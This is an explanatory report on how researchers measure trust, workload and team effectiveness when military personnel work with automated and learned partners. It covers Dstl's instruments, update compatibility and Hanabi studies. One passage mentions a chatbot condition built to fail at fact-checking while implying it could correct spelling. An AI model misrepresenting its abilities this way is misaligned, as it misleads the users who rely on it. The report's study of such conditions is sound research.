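*How much trust is enough?*, from a discussion tool made with Dstl, draws on a 2018 paper by Heather Roff and David Danks about autonomous weapons. They distinguish trust based on predictability, which depends on consistent and reliable behaviour, from a deeper kind that people usually place in one another. A commander can trust a good subordinate without knowing what the subordinate will do, because the commander knows the subordinate's aims and what the subordinate would refuse to do. This knowledge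 is hard to get about a learned model.

A tester can partly solve this by splitting the dimension in two. One part would cover the limits the assistant must respect, such as keeping convoys out of a certain village and leaving a reserve of fuel. Surprises here are always bad, and the tester can count breaches over, say, 1,000 runs. The other part would assess whether the plan worked and whether officers could see why it would work before they had to approve it. The ferry would do well on both parts, but even a brilliant route through the forbidden village would fail on the first, whatever the officers thought of it.

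### Rated trust and actual use

Ranes and colleagues directly compared trust ratings with behaviour in a study at the US Army's aeromedical laboratory. Seventeen Army aviators, who averaged nearly 2,200 flying hours, each completed four five-minute trials on a later version of the multitasking program that Taylor used in 1994. They could hand any of four tasks to the automation, on their own initiative or when prompted. The automation was about 70 per cent accurate in two trials and 90 per cent accurate in the other two. The aviators rated their general tendency to trust automation before the trials, and their trust in this automation after each one.

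Neither rating predicted how long aviators left the automation on, how often they handed it tasks or whether they followed its prompts. The kind of task mattered much more. Aviators handed over resource management in 59 of 68 cases but communications in only 25. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when their workload was high. They used the automation about equally at both levels of accuracy.

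The equal use may have been sensible, even though it looks like poor calibration. Scores rose with the use of automation, and help that is right 70 per cent of the time can still be worth having for someone managing four tasks. The study found no link between trust and use, but it could easily have missed a moderate one, because a correlation across 17 people has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. The researchers also fixed the automation's settings, so the result may not carry over to a machine partner whose behaviour is learned.

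In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues showed pictures of aircraft to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. The cadets then received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

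In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. These figures include rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for differences between the groups. The groups differed little in average trust in AI, which was 0.61 for cadets and 0.59 for the public on a scale from 0 to 1, and a person's attitude to AI did not predict whether they would follow wrong advice.

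Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' advantage, but the cadets were also better at the task. They got 77 per cent right in practice, against 52 per cent for the public, when guessing would have given about 50. People who know the answer have less reason to listen to bad advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

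They also report algorithm aversion in about 44 per cent of rounds for the cadets and 45 per cent for the public. These figures are probably far too high, because people were counted as following advice only if they switched answers. The cadets' results cover 516 rounds, nearly all of the roughly 524 easy rounds with AI advice that the design would produce. They must therefore include many rounds in which the cadet was already right and the AI agreed, and keeping the answer in those rounds was not aversion. The researchers caution that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

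Cadets switched answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they read that testing was still under way. In this experiment the advice was equally likely to be right under either description, although it is reasonable to listen more to a tested adviser. A reassuring note with a new version of the vehicle program could similarly raise operators' reliance, whether or not the new version was better.

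*Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI targeting aid. The researchers found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike could cause high collateral damage. Aversion was lower when the aid explained its recommendations, which is an improvement only if the recommendations are good. When the security writer Bruce Schneier posted the abstract in *AI for Military Support* (2026), one reader wondered whether the participants had been more sceptical because researchers were watching. A log of decisions in ordinary service would help to answer that question.

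People may also ignore the machine. The Australian Army Research Centre published experiments on whether AI decision aids improve ethical choices on the battlefield, and the results led the researchers to question the common assumption that personnel will pay attention to such aids. An operator who never reads the advice will sometimes agree with it by chance, and a tester who counts agreement will record this as reliance. Testers can avoid this mistake by recording the person's answer before and after the advice, as Kahn and colleagues did.

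Other military studies measure an earlier link in Lee and See's chain. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, studied attitudes by surveying officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. In October 2025, Dstl and the American agency DARPA tested medics' willingness to rely on an AI, according to Pathfinder International's *Military medics trial AI to support battlefield decision-making*. Willingness is closer to behaviour than an attitude is, but a medic with a real casualty may decide differently.

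Civilian research offers more support for trust ratings. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people checked facts with an AI that gave a verdict, an explanation and the underlying evidence. Those who trusted the AI more followed its advice more often (a correlation of 0.425), and trust accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in how often people did so. A correlation of that size would have fallen just short of significance in the study of 17 aviators, so the two studies may not conflict. People who trusted the AI more also used the evidence less (a correlation of −0.29). If drone operators behave similarly, a high trust rating is a reason to check whether they are still looking at the picture.

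The timing of the trust question may also matter. Earlier studies had found that a general tendency to trust did not predict reliance on AI. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) therefore took a trust rating after every decision and compared it with what the person did at the next decision if the AI disagreed with their first answer. Drone crews could not rate their trust after every box, but they could do so after every twentieth. Testers could then compare each rating with how the crew handled the next wrong box.

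## Team effectiveness and Dstl's measures

Team effectiveness is how well people and machines together achieve the purpose of their mission. Ratings of workload, awareness and trust describe only the operator, and accuracy tests describe only the machine. A commander also needs to know, for example, whether a drone station's operator and machine will together find a convoy and report it to headquarters in time. Dstl's researchers divided this problem into human work, machine work and the teamwork between them.

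At the drone station, the program marks vehicles and the operator decides whether a truck is a threat. Teamwork includes the operator noticing that the program has missed something, or getting it to follow a particular truck. Testers can study the program alone on stored video and the operator alone on a screen without the program's markings, but they can observe teamwork only when the two work together.

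Suppose a test video contains 100 vehicles, and testers run it in all three ways. The figures are invented.

| Who searches the video | Vehicles reported | False reports |
|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 70 | 5 |
| Program alone | 90 | 20 |
| Operator and program together | 85 | 5 |

When the operator and program work together, the operator wrongly dismisses 8 of the program's 90 correct boxes and finds 3 of the 10 vehicles it missed, so the team finds 85 vehicles. The operator also rejects 15 of the 20 false boxes. The team finds fewer vehicles than the program would alone, but sends a quarter as many false reports. Which result is better depends on the mission, since a missed truck may matter more to a patrol on the road and a false report more to someone planning a strike.

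The team would have reported 97 vehicles instead of 85 if the operator had accepted every correct box and searched for unmarked vehicles as well as an operator working alone, who finds 70 per cent. That target is optimistic, because vehicles that are hard for the program to find may also be hard for a person. But testers can still investigate the gap, which separate tests of the program's accuracy and of the operator would not have revealed.

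Losses of this kind are common. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did better, on average, than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A trial that compares the new station only with an operator working without the program could therefore give a favourable result even if the operator was making the program's output worse.

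American testers have also had to decide what to measure. In *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021) set out a framework for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organisation that works for the US government. The framework helps testers choose measures of team effectiveness, and it includes the machine's own "cognition" among the things to assess. For the vehicle program, that could mean testing what it detects and what it confuses with a truck. Dstl's division puts this under machine work, and testers need it to explain a poor team result. If the team misses trucks under trees, testers have to know whether the program failed to mark them or the operator dismissed the boxes.

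In *Give us a hand, mate!*, a review of teaming research for defence, Patel, Boardman and colleagues argue that designers need to understand the relative strengths of people and machines, and should aim for resilience as well as performance. Resilience needs a separate test because a team that reports 85 vehicles an hour with a working program might, for example, report only 50 in the hour after the program crashes, fewer than the 70 that an operator used to working alone would find.

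### Exploratory and discriminating trials

Dstl distinguishes between exploratory trials, which look for what affects a team, and discriminating trials, which test whether one arrangement differs from another. An exploratory trial of the drone station might use four crews and 20 measures, and the researchers could change the scenario halfway through if they noticed something interesting. A discriminating trial might compare the summer and winter versions of the program. The researchers would choose the main measure beforehand, give every crew the same missions and vary the order of the two versions.

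Confusing the two kinds of trial can produce false findings. Even if the two versions of the program were equally good, 20 independent measures would have about a 64 per cent chance of showing at least one "significant" difference. This does little harm if the researchers treat the difference as an idea to test later, but it could do a lot if the ministry used it to choose a version.

Trials that can reliably detect a difference between two versions of a system also need more people than defence researchers can easily get. If every crew uses both versions, a trial needs about 34 crews to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a medium-sized difference (half a standard deviation). With 12 crews the chance falls to roughly one in three, so finding no difference would be weak evidence that the versions perform equally well.

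### Reward and effort in CAPTEAM

CAPTEAM, one of Dstl's instruments, uses ratings of reward and effort around critical decisions, which makes it more specific than a workload score for a whole mission. An operator may spend 35 quiet minutes watching a road and five frantic minutes on the decision that matters to headquarters, which is whether a column of vehicles is military.

The two ratings are more useful together than either would be alone. Suppose operators rate reward and effort from 1 to 7, and the decision to report a convoy scores 6 for reward and 5 for effort without the vehicle program, but 6 and 2 with it. The operator believes the team achieved as much with less work. If effort had stayed at 5 and reward had fallen to 3, the operator would believe the team had achieved less for the same work, and a workload scale would have shown no change.

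But as with NASA-TLX, an operator who reports every box without looking could give the same ratings as one who checks. To tell the two operators apart, testers would have to compare the reward rating with what the report achieved in the simulation.

The timing of the ratings matters too. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed in 1988 that people rate the same decision more highly when it turns out well, so an operator who has heard that the convoy was real may rate the decision more generously than one who doesn't yet know. Testers could collect ratings before anyone learns the outcome and again afterwards, and use the difference to measure the effect of knowing the outcome.

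If operators choose the critical decisions from memory, they will leave out any they did not know they faced, such as whether to report a truck they never saw. Testers can avoid this gap by choosing some moments from the simulator's record, including those when a well-informed operator would have faced a decision.

### Seven levels of maturity

Dstl also had a seven-level maturity model for judging how far a human-machine team has developed. Maturity models are familiar in defence procurement. From the late 1980s, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed a five-level model to help the US Department of Defense judge the companies that wrote its software. Such models appeal to project managers because a single level is easy to put in a plan and explain to a minister.

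A maturity level is different from a PACT level, which sets only who has authority over one task. A mature team might keep most of its tasks at a low PACT level because the crew has learned that the machine does them badly. Treating more automation as more maturity would penalise that team for good judgement.

Assigning a level to a team is harder when its members develop at different speeds. In December the drone crew has six months' experience with the vehicle program and knows how it behaves. The supplier then installs the winter version. The machine work may be better and the crew's own skills are unchanged, but the teamwork is worse because the crew's knowledge of the program is out of date. Keeping the crew at its old level would hide the decline in teamwork, while lowering it would hide any improvement in the program. Separate levels for human work, machine work and teamwork would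 show both changes.

The steps of such a scale are also unlikely to be equal, so averaging a team at level 2 with one at level 6 does not meaningfully give level 4. Before relying on the levels, Dstl would need to know whether two assessors who watched the same team independently chose the same level, and whether teams with higher levels did better on unfamiliar missions. The second test is more demanding, because assessors can agree and both be wrong about what makes a team effective.

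### REMEDE on a drone mission

REMEDE is the most detailed of the instruments. It is named after six things to consider in a mission: recognise, evaluate, mitigate, execute, dialogue and effects. These cover what the team notices, how it responds and what results. Selcon and Taylor's earlier audit did not cover results. It examined a team's goals, resources, structure and processes, so a team could get credit for good communication even if nothing useful came of it.

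In a hypothetical winter mission, a drone crew must find five supply trucks before the trucks reach a bridge that a friendly patrol is about to cross.

| Element | What happens on the mission | What testers could check |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise | The program marks four trucks, and the operator spots the fifth under snow-covered trees | Trucks found, compared with the simulation |
| Evaluate | The operator realises that the trucks will reach the bridge before the patrol has crossed | The operator's estimate of their arrival time, compared with the true one |
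| Mitigate | One box might contain an ambulance, so the operator zooms in before reporting it | Whether the crew dealt with the risks that testers had planted |
| Execute | The operator sends the report after 50 seconds | Time taken and accuracy of the position |
| Dialogue | The operator tells the program to follow the fifth truck, but it loses the truck and gives no warning | Instructions given, and whether each side received what it needed |
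| Effects | Headquarters stops the patrol short of the bridge | Whether the patrol met the trucks |

The mission succeeds even though the dialogue fails, so a tester who looked only at the effects would find nothing wrong. The fault might then recur on a mission where the fifth truck was the important one. The main advantage of rating the six elements separately is that it can reveal such faults.

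Suppose the crew flies the mission again with the retrained program. It marks all five trucks, but also three tractors. The operator spends 30 seconds on each tractor before dismissing it, so the report goes out after 140 seconds, when the patrol is already on the bridge. Recognition has improved, but execution is slower and the effects are much worse. A regression test on stored video would have shown one more truck and three false boxes, but not that those false boxes could make the team's mission fail.

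Some of the elements overlap. Zooming in on the ambulance both reduces a risk and helps the operator evaluate what is there, so two observers might record it under different headings. Dialogue can happen at any point in a mission. The effects depend partly on people outside the team, since headquarters might have ignored a perfect report. Testers would need written rules for such cases, and would have to practise using them together before their ratings could be compared.

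REMEDE was still unvalidated in 2018, meaning nobody had shown that its ratings measure team effectiveness. Its list of elements is sensible, but the ratings could still be misleading. In 1920 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike found that army officers' ratings of their men on separate qualities, such as intelligence, physique and leadership, were too closely related to be believable, because each officer's general opinion of a man had influenced all of them. Observers using REMEDE who know that the patrol escaped could easily let that outcome influence their ratings in the same way, and give the crew good marks for a dialogue that had failed.

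Testers could validate REMEDE by impairing a single part of the teamwork. They could block the program's warnings on half of the missions, without telling the observers which half, and stop each recording before the outcome. If REMEDE works, the dialogue ratings should fall on the missions with blocked warnings, and the recognition ratings should change much less. Several observers should rate each recording independently, and their ratings should predict how the same crews do on later missions. Dstl's STRATUS trials would count as validation only if they included a comparison of this kind, because using a questionnaire in a trial shows only that people can fill it in.

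Dstl's measures also included a mission risk matrix. A risk matrix normally combines how likely something is to go wrong with how serious it would be. It usefully supplements the other ratings because the same error can have very different consequences. Sending a tractor's position to a clerk who is counting traffic is a nuisance, while sending it to an artillery unit could kill the driver. But such matrices have broad categories, so they may not show a change in risk. If "unlikely" covers 1 to 10 per cent, the share of false reports could rise from 2 to 8 per cent after an update without changing the risk's category.

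### The Strike Warrior III trial

The main published evidence linking these kinds of measures to results comes from Strike Warrior III, a 2011 trial. Situation awareness and decision quality were correlated with the probability of mission success, but workload stress and mental effort were not significantly correlated with it.

It makes sense that awareness and decisions would predict mission success better than workload. A crew that knows where the trucks are and chooses well should be more likely to succeed, but a crew can work hard either because it is coping well with a difficult mission or because it is failing at an easy one. The result also fits Taylor's earlier finding that understanding was the most informative part of SART. If the result is sound, a team with limited testing time that wants to predict mission success should measure awareness and decisions before workload.

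The strength of this evidence depends on who or what estimated the probability of success. A mission either succeeds or fails, so its probability of success has to be estimated. A computer could do this by simulating the rest of the mission many times from the same point. An independent expert could judge it from a recording, or the operators could estimate it themselves, as they might also rate their own awareness and decisions.

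If the same people rated everything, the correlations could come largely from the raters. More confident operators will tend to report better awareness, better decisions and a better chance of success. If confidence accounted for 40 per cent of the variation in each of two ratings, and nothing else connected them, the ratings would have a correlation of 0.4, even if the operators' real awareness had no effect on the mission. Operators may also infer good awareness from a good result, a known weakness of self-ratings.

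The workload result partly answers this objection. If some operators simply gave high numbers for everything, their workload ratings should have been related to success as well. But someone who thinks a mission went brilliantly may have found it exhausting or easy, so confidence could link the ratings of awareness, decisions and success but not workload. Testers could settle the matter only with measures that did not depend on the operators' opinions. They could count targets found, for example, or use SAGAT questions for awareness and have somebody else judge the decisions.

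Sample size matters most for the workload result, because a small trial can easily miss a moderate correlation, as the study of 17 aviators could have done. A correlation must reach about 0.58 to be significant with 12 participants, and about 0.36 with 30. A significant correlation for awareness and a non-significant one for workload would not show that awareness predicts success better. With 20 participants, a correlation of 0.50 would be significant and one of 0.35 would not, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

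A correlation also measures only how closely two variables follow a straight line. Crews may do well with a moderate workload but become inattentive with very little to do and overwhelmed with far too much. Workload would then strongly affect success, but its correlation with success could be close to zero. A project team would be unwise to drop workload from its trials because of this result. Crews that succeed on one exhausting mission may be unable to fly another the next night, and a measure of success for a single mission would not show this.

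### Taylor's verdict in 2018

Taylor evaluated NATO's 2018 symposium on human-autonomy teaming and concluded that there was more enthusiasm for the subject than hard evidence. He had helped to develop the idea and several of the measures, so he had little reason to play the field down. His conclusion also applied to British work, because REMEDE was unvalidated and much of the argument about which measures predict success relied on one trial from 2011.

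Dstl also admitted that its methods for judging tools differ from those needed for non-deterministic agents. A machine is non-deterministic if it can respond differently to the same input, as the planning assistant may, so a single trial shows only one of its possible responses.

Rare mistakes are especially hard to test for. If the assistant sent a convoy through a forbidden village in 2 per cent of its plans, testers would need about 150 plans to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one such mistake. A computer can generate that many in an afternoon, but no headquarters will lend its officers for 150 planning exercises. Testers can instead generate the plans first, then show officers some of the bad ones to see whether they catch the mistakes. This works less well when officers and the assistant develop a plan through a long exchange, because each officer's questions affect what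 the assistant proposes next.

Dstl's distinction differs slightly from the one between fixed and learned machines, because the vehicle-marking program is a learned partner but is normally deterministic while its weights are frozen. Testers can treat it as a tool in that respect, since they would learn nothing new by repeating the same picture.

Research on teaming has grown since 2018. In 2022 Thomas O'Neill and colleagues published a review of 76 empirical articles on people working with autonomous partners. Researchers have been slower to agree on methods. In *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues (2025) still found that researchers lacked requirements for effective research and were using numerous methods, which partly supports Taylor's verdict seven years later. If every group measures teamwork in its own way, nobody can combine the results of the 76 studies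 or tell whether a new machine partner is better than an old one, so the studies may provide much less evidence than their number suggests.

Dstl's October 2025 trials with DARPA tested whether medics would delegate to an AI that shared their way of making decisions. They had the structure of a discriminating trial and were a good experiment on one part of teamwork, but they were far from a measure of the whole team. Dstl hopes that greater confidence in delegating will allow medics to triage and treat larger groups more quickly, and so save lives.

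That would require the AI's decisions to be good as well as familiar. Suppose a medic working alone assesses 10 casualties in an hour and gets 9 right, while a medic working with the AI assesses 20 and gets 17 right. Eight more people receive the right priority, but the number who receive the wrong one rises from one to three. Whether that saves lives depends on what would have happened to the 10 extra casualties if nobody had reached them, and on how serious the three errors were. A rating of willingness to delegate measures neither, and it would be just as high if the team had got only 12 of the 20 right and the medics had not found out.

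## Whether results carry over to learned partners

A trial of a human-machine team produces scores for a few crews, who worked with one version of the machine in scenarios that testers chose. The ministry wants to use those scores to predict how other crews will do on real missions, perhaps with a later version. With a learned partner, there is an argument against doing so:

1. A trial scores people with one version of a partner in chosen scenarios.
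2. The score predicts performance in service only if the partner behaves the same way there.
3. The supplier may update a learned partner, or the partner may act differently in situations nobody listed.
4. So the score may not carry over.

The conclusion follows, but it is modest, because almost any test result *may* fail to carry over. A project team deciding whether to repeat a trial needs to know how likely that failure is and how much the score would change.

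### Testing the premises

The first premise describes what testers usually do, but they could instead run three versions of the vehicle-marking program in the same trial. If crews did about equally well with all three, the result would be better evidence of how they would do with a fourth. Each version would get only a third of the missions, unless the ministry paid for more.

The second premise is too strict, because the partner has to stay the same only in the respects that operators depend on. If a new version draws its boxes slightly sooner, or finds more trucks without making any new mistakes, the crews are no worse off. The premise is also incomplete, because the crew changes as well. Operators who check every box during a two-day trial may check one in ten after six months with the same program. This problem affects trials with all four kinds of partner, including fixed automation.

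Developers freeze many learned systems before use, and this is a common reply to the third premise. But the reply covers only frozen systems, and only until the supplier retrains them. Freezing also doesn't help with situations that nobody listed. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee report written largely with the US Air Force in mind, mentions a Tesla that mistook the moon for a stop light. A car can make that mistake with the same software that passed its tests. The report also describes a program for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched human specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand because of the clinics' surroundings and ways of working. Researchers discovered these causes only when they went there.

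| Kind of partner | Can an update change it? | What happens in a situation nobody listed? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed automation | Only if engineers change the specification | The specification still gives its response |
| Rule-based adaptive aid | Only if somebody rewrites the rules | The rules give its response, but not how the aid and a tired operator will affect each other |
| Frozen learned partner | Not until the supplier retrains it | Only a test can show its response |
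| Learned partner that keeps changing | Yes, perhaps without anyone deciding to | A test can show its response, but the result may soon be out of date |

Another objection is that human crew members change too, and air forces still assess crews. A navigator gets tired, picks up habits and is eventually posted elsewhere. This is a good objection, but it addresses only the problem of a partner that keeps changing. It shows that assessing a changeable team is worthwhile if the assessors return regularly, as they do with aircrew.

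A replacement navigator has passed the same course as the previous one, so the pilot knows roughly what to expect, but no such course limits how much a retrained program can differ from the old one. People also change one at a time, while an update can change every copy of a program at once. If 20 drone stations install a new version on the same day, all 20 crews have an unfamiliar partner, and none of them can ask a crew that already knows it.

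A third objection applies to all four kinds of partner. Operators use NASA-TLX to rate how hard they worked, and they can do so whatever they were working with. The National Academies committee likewise wrote in 2022 that measures of workload and situation awareness "continue to be relevant" for people who work with AI. The scales do still apply, but scores recorded with one partner are no guide to the scores with another.

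### An update that made the team worse

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known experiment on updates. Paid online workers played a game in which they sorted 150 objects into defective and not defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The true answers were random, so workers could not get better at the task itself. They could learn only which objects Marvin got wrong, which might be every blue square, for example.

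For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's advice or pay to have the answer computed, which was always right but earned nothing. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents, and accepting bad advice cost 16. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time at first, so a worker who always accepted would on average earn nothing:

0.80 × 4 − 0.20 × 16 = 0 cents per object

A worker who had learned Marvin's pattern of errors would accept only the good advice and earn 0.80 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object.

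After 75 objects, the researchers updated Marvin to be right 85 per cent of the time. One group got an update compatible with what workers had learned. Marvin might now fail only on *small* blue squares, so all its remaining errors were of a kind they already avoided. Another group got an update that introduced new errors, and a third got one with the same pattern of errors as before.

The game's prices show how a better adviser can make a team worse. Take the extreme case in which all of Marvin's errors after the update are new. A worker who keeps to the old habits still accepts 80 objects in 100, but Marvin is now wrong about 15 of them:

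0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per object

The worker's earnings fall from 3.2 cents to 0.2 cents, although Marvin has improved. With the compatible update, the worker would still earn 3.2 cents by keeping the same habits, and could earn a little more by learning that large blue squares were now safe.

The results were similar. Teams with the incompatible update did worse than teams with no update, while compatible updates improved performance. After the disruption, performance stabilised as workers learned the new pattern.

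The game probably makes this relearning look easier than it would be in service, because Marvin's errors followed a simple rule and workers found out after every object whether they had been right. A drone operator may never find out whether a box contained a truck. But the operator can examine the image inside the box, whereas the workers had no way to judge an object for themselves. A drone crew should therefore depend less on knowing when the program tends to err, at least for the boxes it draws.

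Bansal and colleagues also proposed a measure of compatibility that needs no human participants. It is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Suppose the old vehicle program gets 80 of 100 pictures right and the new one gets 90 right. If the old version also got the new version's 10 errors wrong, the score is 80/80, or 1. If all 10 errors are on pictures the old version got right, the score is 70/80, or 0.875. The two updates are equally accurate, but the second is more likely to make errors that crews don't expect.

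The researchers then trained prediction programs on real data about reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, first with 200 examples and then with 5,000. The larger sets made every program more accurate, but the compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76. In the worst case, the new version was wrong about 60 per cent of the cases that the old one had got right. Monthly retraining of a mature program should usually change it less than these updates, which used 25 times as much data.

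Developers can reduce the problem during training. Training normally adjusts a program to reduce a penalty for its errors. Bansal and colleagues added a second penalty for errors on cases the old version got right:

total penalty = ordinary penalty + λ × penalty for new errors

The developer chooses λ, the weight of the second penalty. The researchers found that a moderate weight could make an update more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but that making it highly compatible could reduce accuracy considerably.

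A follow-up, *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), fitted the penalty to individual users, because an error matters less to a user who never relied on the program for such cases. This improved the trade-off by 12.7 per cent on average, but the results varied widely between users. If the Ministry of Defence took this approach, every crew would have a different version of the program, so a trial with one crew would provide less evidence about the others.

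### Learned partners in Hanabi

The card game Hanabi has become a standard test of whether machines can co-operate. Players build five piles of cards in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Each player can see the partner's cards but not their own, and can communicate only through a limited number of hints. A good player must therefore work out why the partner gave a particular hint.

Learned programs soon became excellent at Hanabi when playing with copies of themselves, but they could do very badly with other partners because they had developed private conventions, such as using a colour hint to mean "discard your fifth card". In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), pairs of learned programs from separate training runs scored barely above zero. In *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents* (2020), Canaan, Gao and colleagues found that most of their learned programs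 played well only with partners they had met in training, though training with one partner produced a much more general style of play.

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) tested two programs as partners for people. SmartBot followed written rules, while Other-Play had learned the game, and its designers had trained it to avoid private conventions. Twenty-nine adults each played three games with one program and three with the other, without knowing which was which. The study was meant to collect opinions as well as scores, so the players rated each game and compared the two partners at the end.

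The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), but the players strongly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better player. One participant scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, but still reported the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. The 19 experienced players judged the learned partner more harshly than the ten novices did. That could matter for defence, where the first users of a new system are often experts.

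Players were split, however, on which partner had made them work harder, and their comments help explain why. Those who reported low workload with Other-Play had often become frustrated and given up on teamwork. One player, whose hints Other-Play kept ignoring, said, "At this point, I don't know what the point is." A low workload score with a partner like this could therefore be a warning that the player has stopped trying to cooperate. The players also completed NASA-TLX, but the researchers left out the results for lack of space.

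The 2021 result did not hold for learned partners in general. In a larger study of 241 people, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tested eight programs, and some of the learned ones received among the highest teamwork ratings. These had been trained with off-belief learning, which discourages private conventions. Players had liked Other-Play much less than SmartBot in 2021, but in this study the two received similar teamwork ratings. Results with one learned partner may therefore not carry over to another, even in the same game.

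Ratings were again a poor guide to results. The correlation between a team's score and the player's rating of its teamwork was 0.35. Excluding a program that made random moves reduced it to 0.20, which means that scores accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings. Players seemed to care more about obvious blunders, such as discarding a card that the program knew it could play. Siu and colleagues estimated that each additional percentage point of such discards went with a 9-point fall on a 35-point rating. That figure is an extrapolation, because only the random program made this mistake in more than about 0.5 per cent of its moves.

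### Newer team measures

Most of these ratings came from questions that the researchers had adapted for their own experiment. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) presents two scales developed for wider use. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 statements about the partner, such as "I had the feeling that the agent made clear what it wanted to achieve." The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements about the team as a whole, the person's own contribution and the partner's. People rate each statement from 1 to 6. Researchers can use versions for human partners to compare a machine with a colleague.

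Ninety-four students played two games of Hanabi with each of three partners. Average cooperativity was 4.1 for another person, 3.7 for a rule-based program and 2.4 for a learned program. The learned program scored much lower than the rule-based one, but it had trained only with that program, so the researchers expected it to do badly with unfamiliar partners. The person scored slightly higher than the rule-based program, but participants found out whether their partner was human before they filled in the scales, which may have affected the difference.

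The cooperativity scale can therefore distinguish a good machine partner from a bad one, at least when the difference is this large. It is less clear whether it can detect a monthly update. Attig and colleagues checked the scales against other ratings and the expected order of the partners, not against game scores. The three items on a person's own contribution were also not very consistent with one another in the Hanabi games. Their reliability was 0.37 to 0.50, where researchers usually want at least 0.7, so testers should be wary of reporting that part on its own.

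In another of their studies, 182 people checked facts with a chatbot, which is closer to a headquarters planning assistant. The chatbot was built on the language model GPT-4o Mini and had four versions. One corrected errors, one also supplied sources, one simplified the text without being asked, and one failed at the task while implying that it could correct spelling. All four used the same model, so a supplier could make changes of this size without retraining the model.

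American testers have instead listed what to observe. Wojton and colleagues divide team measures into capabilities, interactions and performance. Interactions include how members shift work to one another and whether they divide their attention sensibly. They argue that nobody can predict a team's performance from its individual members, and that testers who look only at mission results will miss weaknesses. Dstl's REMEDE ratings rest on a similar idea. But in 2021 Wojton and colleagues left machines that learn to their "next steps", and their list of measures does not establish how long a measurement stays valid.

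### Workload and awareness in recent trials

Recent experiments with learned or more autonomous partners still use the old scales, and in some of them lower workload has accompanied better performance. In *NestRL* (2026), people played a cooking game with two learned partners, one of them trained to adapt to the person. Participants first practised with rule-based partners, then played two rounds with each learned partner, completing NASA-TLX after every round. Teams improved over successive attempts with the adaptive partner but stayed about level with the other. Players also reported lower mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration, on average, with the adaptive partner.

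In *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026), participants flew a simulated Rafale fighter on a mission to hit ground targets, refuel in the air and avoid missiles. They flew without help, with a simple autopilot they could switch on, and with an AI that recommended taking over the aircraft's height and heading. They could accept or reject its recommendations.

| Average result | No help | Simple autopilot | AI recommendations |
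|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 64% | 81% | 89% |
| Missed strikes | 33% | 12.5% | 8% |
| NASA-TLX workload, out of 20 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |
| SART "situation complexity", out of 20 | 14.4 | 12.8 | 11.6 |

Workload fell as performance rose, as the designers had hoped. But this was a pilot study, and the averages are consistent with only eight flights in each condition, or four people flying each condition twice. The researchers list the flights in the order no help, autopilot, AI, then repeat that sequence. If everyone flew them in that order, practice would have favoured the AI. The partner was also a "simplified autonomous agent", so the study is better evidence about adjustable help than about learned behaviour.

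The SART figures don't show that awareness improved, because complexity is one of the scale's measures of demand. Paul and colleagues would need the ratings of understanding, or SAGAT-style questions, to find out whether the pilots knew more.

A team's average workload can also hide differences between its members. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports NASA-TLX ratings from groups of senior and junior members who made decisions with a language model. Juniors' ratings for time pressure averaged 3.92 in the baseline condition, 4.50 when the model offered counterarguments and 4.92 when it mediated. Seniors' ratings averaged 3.26, 3.64 and 3.50. These differences are small compared with the spread between individuals, but they suggest that testers should give the scale to everyone who works with a planning assistant, including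 those who don't instruct it.

The studies support a limited use of workload scales with learned partners. A fall in workload is a good sign if results improve at the same time, as they did in the cooking game and the flight simulator. Without measuring results, testers can't tell whether workload fell because the partner was helping or because the player had given up. Researchers have tested awareness much less, because they have often asked people how a learned partner made them feel but seldom checked what those people knew.

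### What to add to a trial

The National Academies committee wrote in 2022, before language-model assistants were common, but most of its advice on testing is still useful. It considered the US military's usual practice of running development tests and then operational tests reasonable for deterministic machines but unsustainable for systems that contain AI. It called for user testing before every software update, especially when the update changes what users see or how the system behaves. This goes further than the British requirement to involve users in tests after retraining, because it would make user testing a condition of release.

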